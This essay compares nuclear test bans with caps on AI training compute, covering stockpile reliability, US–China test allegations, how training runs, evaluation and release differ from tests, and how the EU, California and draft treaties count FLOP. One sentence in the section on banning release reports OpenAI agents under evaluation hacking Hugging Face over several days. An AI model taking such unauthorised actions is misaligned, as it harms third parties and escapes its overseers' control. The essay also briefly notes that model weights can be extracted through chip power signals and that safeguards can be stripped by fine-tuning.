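Some weapon designers and the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank near Washington, doubt that simulation and subcritical experiments can replace tests indefinitely. They expect confidence in the weapons to decline. As parts age, factories replace them with slightly different ones, and each replacement makes the warhead less like the one tested in Nevada. Each change may matter little, but nobody has tested their combined effect. The people with firsthand experience of testing are also leaving. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last test is now 64. Livermore's failures in the 1950s are also a warning, although they involved new designs rather than old ones with replacement parts.

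Most of these objections have good replies. Garwin points out that the nuclear powers always did most of their maintenance on weapons in service without tests, which fits Fetter's finding that tests rarely revealed unsuspected faults. Officials responsible for the weapons have also said repeatedly that they can manage without tests. In May 2024, NNSA's deputy administrator for defense programs, Marvin Adams, saw "no technical need" to resume them, ExecutiveGov reported.

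Plutonium used to be the biggest worry, because it slowly damages itself as it decays. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) write in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that a recent JASON study found that the plutonium in American weapons is aging slowly and that the aging does not call their present performance into question. NNSA at first withheld an unclassified summary of the study, then released it in the summer of 2026. Spaulding and Asplund regard the finding as evidence against NNSA's hurry to make new pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. The agency wants to produce 80 a year as close to 2030 as possible. But the plutonium will not last forever, and Garwin doubted that a weapon would still work after 100 years without remanufacture.

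The doubters may have a better argument in the condition of the laboratories, because neglecting the substitutes for testing could reduce confidence in the warheads as much as the weapons' aging could. The National Ignition Facility and the Z machine are nearing 20 and 30 years old, and GAO reports that both need refurbishment to reduce the risk of catastrophic failure. NNSA warned in a 2022 review that some needed capability might be unavailable between 2035 and 2040 if the agency did not invest in time. Laboratory contractors estimated that they would need another $1.2 billion a year for scientific staff, though NNSA considered their figures unreliable and has not produced better ones.

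The officials who assess the US arsenal have found it sound for more than 30 years, but no one has checked their judgments against a nuclear explosion. The judgments are therefore stronger evidence of the officials' confidence than of the weapons' reliability. A few new tests wouldn't settle the matter either. On balance, the evidence favors the view of the National Research Council committee and the Arms Control Association that the United States has no technical need to resume testing, at least while it keeps its present designs and pays for their upkeep.

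The same critics also suspect that Russia and China gain an advantage by testing secretly at low yields. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarizes the 2012 committee's estimates of what a state could gain at different yields. Explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield fission weapons. Those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its implosion designs and try out compact weapons. Both ranges are well below the several kilotons that the committee thought necessary for a new type of strategic weapon.

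### The dispute over resuming tests

On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile flights. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that he gave the order to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, although the Department of Energy tests warheads. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clear up what he meant.

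Energy Secretary Chris Wright then gave a much milder explanation, saying that the tests would be on "new systems" and would check all the other parts of a weapon, and that Nevadans need not worry about seeing a mushroom cloud. The Exchange Monitor took him to mean subcritical experiments, which NNSA already carries out. If so, the announcement changed little. But Wright's account is hard to reconcile with what Trump told 60 Minutes at about the same time, that Russia and China were testing deep underground "and we're gonna test also," as quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

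Since 2019 the State Department has accused Russia of carrying out weapons experiments with a nuclear yield, which the United States considers a breach of the test ban. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied to Trump that Russia knew of no one who was testing, and that its recent trial of a nuclear-powered missile was not a nuclear test. A few days later President Putin told officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests.

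The United States made its first direct accusation against China on February 6, 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told a conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later described a very small seismic event near China's test site that he said was almost certainly an explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China called the charge "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext for its own tests. Liang reports that neither the test ban treaty's monitoring organization nor NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, could confirm the event's cause.

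The allegation is unproven but not implausible. China has only 45 known tests to check its simulation programs against, so it has more to learn from another explosion than the United States does, particularly while it is expanding its arsenal. If the allegation is true, it suggests that Chinese designers found simulation and subcritical experiments insufficient for something they wanted to do.

As of October 2026, the United States had not resumed nuclear explosions. The Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) noted that NNSA's 2027 budget request had no line for them, although a Senate committee asked the agency for a briefing on its readiness to conduct one. The official estimate has long been that an explosion would take 24 to 36 months after a president gives the order. On that timetable, even an order given on the day of Trump's announcement would have led to an explosion no earlier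 than late 2027. The agency's emphasis is changing, however. Its head, Williams (2026), told Congress in April that NNSA would no longer define itself solely as a "scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said in October 2026 that no state was openly violating the test ban treaty and that no one had independently confirmed the American accusations. He also predicted that an American test would set off tests by other countries (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected the same and thought those countries would use the opportunity to catch up. The United States has the most test data of any country, so its rivals would probably learn more from a new round of testing than American designers would.

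## Finding where the training run falls in making an AI model

A nuclear test comes near the end of a weapon program, when a device already exists, while a training run comes closer to the middle of an AI project. Researchers spend months on experiments and forecasts before the run. Afterward, they evaluate the model, often use it inside the company and eventually release it. The run's place in this sequence largely determines what a compute cap would stop.

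### From the first experiment to release

Researchers usually start by testing an idea on a small model, such as a new arrangement of the model's parts or a new mix of training text. Compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a trial model with a thirtieth of the full-size model's parameters and a thirtieth of its tokens takes about a nine-hundredth of the compute. Some ideas that help a small model don't help a large one, so developers repeat the trials at several sizes. Engineers often call the trials that prepare for a final run "derisking runs," according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power.

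The same trials let researchers forecast how a larger model will do. When they plot a language model's prediction error against its training compute, the points tend to fall on a smooth curve, which they call a scaling law. A common form is:

error ≈ E + a / C^b

Here C is the compute, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and a and b are numbers that researchers fit to the small runs. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 11 percent. A developer can often extend the curve to predict the error of a run hundreds of times larger than any it has tried.

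But the error measures only how well the model guesses the next token. It doesn't tell anyone how well the model will write software, or whether it could help someone break into a bank. Many people found GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointing for such a large model. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

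Pretraining has usually been the largest single computation in making an AI model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. With 70,000 chips running for 128 days at $2 an hour per chip, that run would cost about $430 million. Training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In July 2026 Grok 4 was still the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or 500 times the cap in the Scher draft. Very large runs are also becoming common. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset came out in February 2025, and the group projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

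Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant or an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Until about September 2024, post-training typically took a hundredth as much compute as pretraining. Developers then found better ways to use reinforcement learning on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and began to use much more compute for post-training. In 2025 Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, but Epoch didn't expect that pace to last much more than a year.

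The developer can't find out in any detail what the model can do until it is finished. Evaluators then give it exam questions, programming tasks and dangerous requests, and let it work as an agent on practice computer systems. They only have to run the model, so a single evaluation needs far fewer chips than training did. Employees may also start using the model, including for AI research, before customers can. Barnett counts a model that could greatly speed up AI research as dangerous even if the company never releases it, because it might help build a more dangerous successor.

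Once a model is released, it brings in revenue, and running it for customers becomes a large expense. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on running its models and $4.1 billion on compute for research and training. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, the company spent $5.6 billion on compute of all kinds and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

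### Experiments and final runs

Developers spend much more on compute for other research and training than for the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on compute for research and training with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. It counts both pretraining and post-training as part of a final run.

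| Company | Period | Compute for research and training | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money bought experiments, basic research, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and models that the companies never released.

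The estimates are rough. OpenAI's total comes from press reports of documents that included projections for the last months of the year. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, close to the other two. Still, the two much smaller Chinese companies, whose totals come from their own stock-market filings, show the same general pattern as OpenAI, which is reassuring.

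These are also shares of money, whereas a compute cap limits arithmetic operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and machines sit idle while researchers look for mistakes. If experiments got half as many operations out of each dollar, OpenAI's final runs would still account for a minority of its operations, about 18 percent instead of 9.6 percent.

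A compute cap would therefore directly forbid only a small part of what AI companies do with their research computers. The cap could still be useful, because a step that uses little compute can be indispensable. A low cap would also affect runs before the final one. Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The Scher draft's cap is 10^24 FLOP, so it would forbid even a trial run a fifth the size of GPT-4o's. Researchers could do many small experiments but not the larger ones that show whether an idea still works at scale. The draft's separate limits on research are meant to cover much of what the cap would still allow.

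The figures also suggest that breaking a cap might cost much less than developing a frontier model did in the first place, because a government could skip much of the exploration and pay mainly for the final run. Denain and Wu point out that a company could copy the leaders' results for a fraction of the original cost by reading their publications, studying their models or simply knowing that something is possible. If so, such a company should spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

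### How necessary, late and discrete a run is

Nobody knows how to make a new base model, meaning a model as it comes out of pretraining, without a training run. Before training, the weights are only random numbers and the model is useless. In this respect, training runs are much more of a chokepoint than nuclear tests were for simple fission bombs. South Africa built a small arsenal of such bombs without a nuclear test.

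A developer can skip pretraining by improving a base model it already has, though someone had to train that model first. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its first reasoning models, the o-series, on GPT-4o and its smaller version, using 1 to 30 percent as much compute as the base models took. A necessary training run may also fall below a given compute cap, because better methods can produce the same model with less compute.

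The training run comes late enough in development that a cap on it would not stop most of the research. A developer could do the permitted experiments, prepare the data, write the training program and wait. If the cap then lapsed, or the developer decided to break it, a run like GPT-4.5's would take three to five and a half months. That is much less than the two to three years the United States would need to prepare a nuclear test.

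In the meantime, the chips could still run models for users. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and over that year it devoted roughly half of its compute to running models for users. GPT-4.5's run would have needed 2 to 6 percent of the year-end total. A treaty that lets companies keep serving customers therefore leaves them with far more chips than a prohibited run requires.

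However, developers who had spent years under a cap would probably need more time than the run takes. They would have little recent experience of training at the forbidden scale, and small trials can't teach them everything about it. For example, Epoch AI argues that when new post-training methods appeared, OpenAI applied them to a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because using them on the larger model would have taken too much time, data and experimental compute. A cap would interrupt learning at that scale, much as a test ban interrupts corrections to an advanced warhead.

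The training run comes after much of the research but before anyone knows what the model can do. Livermore's weapon designers had an expected yield before a test, though it was sometimes badly wrong. AI developers can estimate a model's prediction error in advance, but that is a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, where nobody can see the edge but everyone knows it is getting closer. Someone who accepts the comparison has good reason to stop early. But a cap forbids harmless models along with dangerous ones, and the people who set it can't know how many of each it blocks.

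Training runs are less discrete than nuclear tests. A large run lasts for months, and the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Engineers restart from the latest checkpoint if chips fail, and they can extend the run with more data if the results look promising. Months later, they may use the finished weights as the starting point for another model. Epoch AI's estimates for the updates of GPT-4o range from 1 percent to 100 percent of the original model's compute, so some may have been minor adjustments and others nearly as big as the first run. A developer may also use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. The drafters of a cap would have to decide what counts as one run, and whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total.

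### What a run leaves behind

A nuclear test produces measurements, which help the testers only if they build more devices. A training run also teaches the developer something, but it mainly produces a working model that the developer can copy and use. This is probably the most important difference between the two steps.

As a result, a single prohibited training run could be worth much more to a violator than a single secret nuclear test. Even experienced nuclear powers typically used several tests to develop a new weapon model, so a state that secretly carried out one would usually still be some way from a new warhead. One prohibited training run might produce the model the cap was meant to prevent. Suppose that inspectors have a 30 percent chance of stopping each violation. A state that needs six tests, the typical American number, completes all six about 12 percent of the time (0.7⁶),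 while a developer that needs one run succeeds 70 percent of the time.

That calculation somewhat understates the cap's value. A run lasts months, which gives inspectors much longer to stop it than they would have with an explosion. A developer may also need more than one run. Companies train models they never release, and GPT-4.5 shows that even an experienced developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that disappoints. But a disappointing model still works, unlike a warhead that fizzles, and its owner can try to improve it with more post-training.

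Stopping a run partway also achieves less than stopping a test. A state that calls off a test gets none of the measurements it wanted, but a developer that shuts down a run still has the latest checkpoint. Under the scaling law above, with b at 0.05, training with half the compute leaves the removable part of the error only about 3.5 percent higher than a full run would. The checkpoint may need a little extra training to reach that level, since developers usually plan for the weights to settle toward the end of a run. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a run stopped a fifth of the way through has already used about as much compute as the largest run of the year before.

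A government also can't reliably undo a run by ordering the developer to delete the model. In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the weights, and saved checkpoints add more. Barnett argues that even a complete and tamper-proof log of the run wouldn't prove that every copy was gone. Someone might have extracted the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, such as their power use, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a country that erased every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival.

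As a partial remedy, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and watching that data center closely. This seems worth doing, but it has to start before the training run does. Barnett points out that if surveillance begins only when officials learn that a model is dangerous, someone may already have taken a copy.

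The knowledge from a nuclear test can spread too, as it reportedly did from France to Israel. But whoever receives test data still needs uranium or plutonium and a factory, while whoever receives a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. In this respect weights are more like bomb material than test results, except that people can copy them. Klyman and Piliero add that governments have a fairly good chance of noticing when reactors, centrifuges and scientists cross a border. But once a developer has openly released a model, very little can stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it.

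A compute cap is therefore much more effective before a dangerous model exists than afterward. At first, governments have to control only the very large groups of chips that can train a frontier model, but once a dangerous model exists, they also have to control every group that could run it, some of which may be just a few chips in a rented office. The Scher draft lets people keep using existing models on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. In the August 2025 talk, Scher said this worked because, to Scher's knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model, and that the line would have to move if someone did.

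### Whether evaluation or release is the better counterpart

If a training run makes the product, perhaps the counterpart of a nuclear test is the evaluation that follows. The match is quite close, because evaluators examine a model that already exists, find out how well it performs and leave its weights unchanged. The results can surprise them as much as test results surprised Livermore's designers in the 1950s. Releasing a model also resembles a nuclear test, since several countries carried out their first tests partly to announce that they had the bomb.

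In function, a nuclear test is more like evaluating a model than training one, but evaluation would be a poor step to ban. A nuclear test is expensive and uses up the device, whereas evaluators can question the same model thousands of times on a few chips. Ordinary use is also informative, since an employee who asks the model to fix a program learns something about how well it does so. No treaty could sensibly forbid such use while allowing the model to exist.

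Uncertainty about whether a system will work also restrains an AI company less than it restrains an army. Generals want to know in advance that a warhead will work because they may have only one chance to use it. A company can give an unfamiliar model unimportant work, check the results and gradually trust it with more. A ban on evaluation would mostly keep careful developers from learning about the dangers of models they already have.

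A ban on release would have more effect. It would cut off the revenue that pays for further training and keep open-weight models off the internet. But the company would still have the weights, and its staff could use them for AI research unless governments restricted that too, as Lifland and colleagues propose. Thieves could also steal the weights. Nor would a ban on release prevent harm that occurs before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under evaluation carried out a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

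Governments have better reason to require evaluations than to forbid them. Klyman and Piliero recommend rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before a company deploys an advanced model. Under an international agreement, each side would have to be sure that inspectors were examining the right model, that neither party was leaking secrets, and that the evaluation measured what it should. Scher and Thiergart think technical methods could eventually help with the first two problems, but they warned in 2024 that the science of evaluation was still at an early stage. Even an excellent evaluation would come after the weights exist, so a government that acted on an alarming result would still have to find any copies of them.

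## Defining the banned act

A 100-kiloton blast is clearly a nuclear test, and a four-month computation on 70,000 chips is clearly a training run. Smaller cases are harder to classify, because weapons laboratories do experiments in which some nuclei split, and AI developers constantly adjust the weights of models they already have. Both kinds of ban therefore need a threshold.

### What counts as a nuclear explosion

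The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions but doesn't give a technical definition of them. According to the National Research Council committee, the meaning depends on the negotiating history and the parties' shared understanding of what they agreed to. This lets governments consider doubtful activities case by case. It also leaves room for argument, which troubles some people, but the committee didn't attempt a definition.

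A good definition of a nuclear test would be hard to write. The release of nuclear energy can't be the criterion, because every power reactor releases it. A yield limit low enough to prohibit certain weapon experiments would also prohibit some laser fusion shots, because a successful shot can release more nuclear energy than those experiments do.

In its analysis, the US State Department says the treaty "prohibits only explosions, not all activities involving a release of nuclear energy," and lists activities that are permitted. These include computer modeling, laser fusion, research on the properties of explosives and nuclear materials, subcritical experiments, reactor operation, and experiments with pulsed reactors and with machines that deliver sudden bursts of electrical power.

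The parties' understanding of the ban as it applies to weapon experiments is called "zero yield." President Clinton announced in August 1995 that the United States would insist on a "true zero yield" ban. Florick, an Air Force officer, argued in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments* (1996) that the treaty should instead allow very small explosions, partly out of concern that a stricter ban could leave some country's weapons unsafe or unreliable. In 2011 the State Department reviewed public statements by the five recognized nuclear powers and concluded that all parties had accepted zero yield by the end of the negotiations.

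The zero-yield standard draws the line at a physical threshold, the point where a chain reaction begins to sustain itself. A subcritical experiment is legal because its reaction dies out, even though some nuclei split and release energy.

### Hydronuclear experiments

A hydronuclear experiment crosses that boundary only slightly. The United States has historically used the term for yields below 2 kilograms of explosive equivalent, and Russia for yields up to 100 kilograms. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, classed anything below a ton as a laboratory experiment and left it out of the catalog of Soviet nuclear tests. In a separate catalog, he counted 85 hydronuclear experiments at the Semipalatinsk test site between 1958 and 1989.

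A zero-yield treaty bans all such experiments, whichever definition a country uses. Some people suspect that Russia still considers them acceptable, although the State Department cites Russian statements to the contrary.

The United States has also defined nuclear tests in a way that suited its own laboratories. During the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, Los Alamos carried out 35 hydronuclear experiments and Livermore 11, all for safety purposes. After the moratorium had begun, the laboratories recognized that some weapons already in production might produce a nuclear yield if an accident set off their explosives at a single point, and they could no longer check this with ordinary tests. President Eisenhower ruled that the experiments were not nuclear weapon tests because they were limited to one pound of explosive equivalent. The largest released less than a hundredth of a pound.

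Eisenhower's ruling was self-serving but probably did little harm. The committee found no significant advantage to a state from testing below one ton, apart from making its weapons safer against accidents. It thought such experiments might help Russia maintain or modernize its arsenal but were unlikely to give it new strategic capabilities outside its test experience. The dispute over 2 or 100 kilograms therefore matters more for trust between governments than for the weapons they can build.

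### Compute thresholds in law and in draft treaties

A student can train a tiny model on a laptop, and the same procedure with far more compute produces a frontier model. There is no physical threshold between the two like the one between a chain reaction that dies out and one that sustains itself. A compute cap therefore has to set a numerical limit, as the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty did when it capped underground tests at 150 kilotons.

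The laws that already use compute thresholds do not ban anything above them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk." Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

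The 10^25 figure dates from 2023 and is now low for a frontier model. In April, Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission did include a review in its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The amendment to the Act that took effect in July did not roll back anything already in force (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

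The EU treats later training differently depending on who does it. If the original developer trains a model further, before or after release, the result is still legally the same model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025). Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If that company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

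California's threshold is ten times the EU's. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer count toward the total. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new one only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10^26, for reporting requirements, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

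Draft treaties would use the numbers as actual limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four set a compute threshold: the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2025). The other four concentrate on verification.

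| Draft | Bans runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Bans computing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | No limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No threshold | No limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

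The highest caps are a thousand times the lowest. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be legal under the last two drafts. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal only under the first. The speed limits can matter more than the caps on total compute. A developer limited to 10^19 operations per second would need more than three years to reach 10^27, so the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would rule out many runs that its cap allows.

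Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods and want a margin in case training becomes more efficient. Their post-training limit deals mainly with models that exist before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with openly released weights. Governments can't stop people from using such models, but they could forbid large modifications. The monitoring threshold is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, since 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach it.

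For a training run between the monitoring line and the cap, a developer would have to submit its code, data and compute estimate, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. *Article IV*, a parallel version of the draft, instead treats 30 days without a reply as approval, unless the agency asks for more time.

### What to add up

A compute threshold is of little use until drafters decide which compute counts toward it. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out test runs and post-training. This omission matters more as post-training grows. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the EU AI Act's threshold might miss what makes reasoning models capable unless regulators stretched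 the meaning of the Act's phrase "cumulative compute" quite far.

The EU's compute total includes pretraining and other activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A drafter who follows this approach has to settle several awkward cases.

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are inference, and only the adjustments that follow change the weights. A rule that counts only the adjustments may miss a large share of the compute. The Scher draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, and it names reinforcement learning, so the attempts presumably count.

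Generating synthetic data with an existing model changes no weights, so on a literal reading of the Scher definition it isn't a training run. A developer could therefore use any amount of compute for it. The EU approach avoids that loophole, but if one batch of synthetic data helps to train five models, the drafter must decide whether to count all the compute used to generate it toward each model's total.

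An abandoned training run adds nothing to the final model's weights, though it may have taught the engineers a lot. Counting all abandoned runs would turn a limit on models into a limit on research budgets, since final runs use only a minority of research compute. It is more sensible to exclude them, as long as the rule still counts any run whose checkpoint the developer later uses.

Engineers can average the weights of several models that share a starting point, and the merged model may combine some of their skills. Averaging takes almost no compute. Unless the rule adds up the compute used to train all the parent models, a developer could keep each one below the cap and merge them into a model the cap was supposed to prevent.

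**Successive runs.** The Scher limits apply to each training run, and the definitions don't specify whether later runs add to earlier ones. Ten rounds of post-training on an old model, each just under 10^23 FLOP, would total nearly 10^24. Inspectors would have to approve each of those rounds. But rounds below 10^22 need no approval, and a hundred of them could also total nearly 10^24. The drafters could close this gap by counting all training of a model since the agreement began.

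Even a single operation needs a definition, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. An operation on 8-bit numbers is less work than one on 16-bit numbers, so a developer might want to count it as half. The Scher draft counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to less precise arithmetic doesn't reduce the total.

Drafters must also decide who is responsible for the count. According to Freshfields, when several organizations develop a model together, the EU usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself. A cap would need an equally clear rule. Otherwise, one company could do the pretraining and another the post-training, with each reporting only its own share.

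### One project under several rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the final pretraining run takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training takes another 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of the training text came from an older model with 500 billion active parameters, which wrote a trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so writing them added 10^24 FLOP. The company also abandoned an earlier run after 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

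| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run only | 7.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| The same, plus post-training | 9.2 × 10^24 | Below |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.02 × 10^25 | Above |
| The same, plus the abandoned run | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above |

The EU counts synthetic data, so the model would presumably pose systemic risk there, though it would not under the usual count, which includes only pretraining. The model would fall below California's threshold in all of these cases, but the pretraining run alone would exceed the Scher cap and be illegal.

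Suppose a second company then gives the finished model another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. This is more than a third of the original total if that total is 7.8 × 10^24, which makes the second company the provider of a new model, but less than a third if the total is 1.02 × 10^25. A more inclusive count therefore makes the EU's rule stricter for the first company and more lenient for the second. The Scher draft avoids this by using a fixed limit, which the second company would exceed thirtyfold.

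These differences have little practical effect, although they are large in law. The highest total in the table is about 1.5 times the lowest. Under a scaling law with b at 0.05, that much extra compute would reduce the removable part of a model's error by only about 2 percent. Drafters can allow for this ambiguity by setting the cap a little lower. Loopholes that a developer can use repeatedly, such as merging or successive rounds of post-training, are much more serious because no fixed margin can make up for them.

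### Compute as a proxy for danger

The 150-kiloton limit applied to the size of the explosion, which was what its drafters cared about, whereas a compute cap limits an input in the hope that it tracks how dangerous the resulting model will be. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities.

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models that need little compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model that proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in less than six hours after researchers redirected it to look for them. To catch such models, Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. But it is hard to check how much of a model's training data is biological,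 and some specialized models may use so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them.

The count also misses much of what happens after pretraining. Fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost. Some of these methods don't change the weights, so even a rule that counts all training compute would miss them. Users can also use more compute at inference, for example by asking the same question many times and picking the best answer. And as training methods improve, a given amount of compute produces a more capable model.

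Judging models by compute also overstates the danger of some of them. The European Commission gives the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times its threshold for general-purpose models. The model would not count as general-purpose because it does only one narrow job. The Commission can exempt such a model after examining it.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Their best reply is that developers must plan their chips and data anyway, so they know before training starts whether a run will exceed a threshold. Compute is also fairly objective. Two evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and neither can easily prove that it couldn't, but they should get similar results when they count operations under the same rules.

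This reply is particularly strong for a ban, which has to work before the model exists. Compute is easier to limit than nuclear yield in one respect, because a developer can count operations during a run and stop at the limit, while Livermore's designers couldn't be sure of a yield until the device exploded. However, being able to measure compute in advance doesn't make it a better measure of danger.

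For that reason, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny. EU law works roughly this way. A provider can contest its model's classification, and the Commission can add a model below 10^25 FLOP if it is capable enough. A cap gives governments less opportunity to correct mistakes, because they can't evaluate a model that nobody was allowed to train. The Scher draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but officials would have to grant them based on what a developer says it intends to build.

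## Estimating how fast algorithmic efficiency weakens a compute cap

A fixed compute cap weakens as developers learn to train better models with the same amount of compute. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had in 2020. It does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho, uses the pair to estimate how quickly training has improved. A cap set at GPT-3's level in 2020 would still have allowed developers to build a much better model five years later.

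Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. If it improves threefold, 10^24 FLOP produces a model that used to take 3 × 10^24. Despite the name, it includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

### How developers get more from the same compute

Some of the gains come from a model's architecture, the way its parts fit together. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token after another. The transformer, introduced that year, compares many tokens at once and reaches the same accuracy with much less compute. Many newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, are also "mixtures of experts," which use only some of their parameters on each token.

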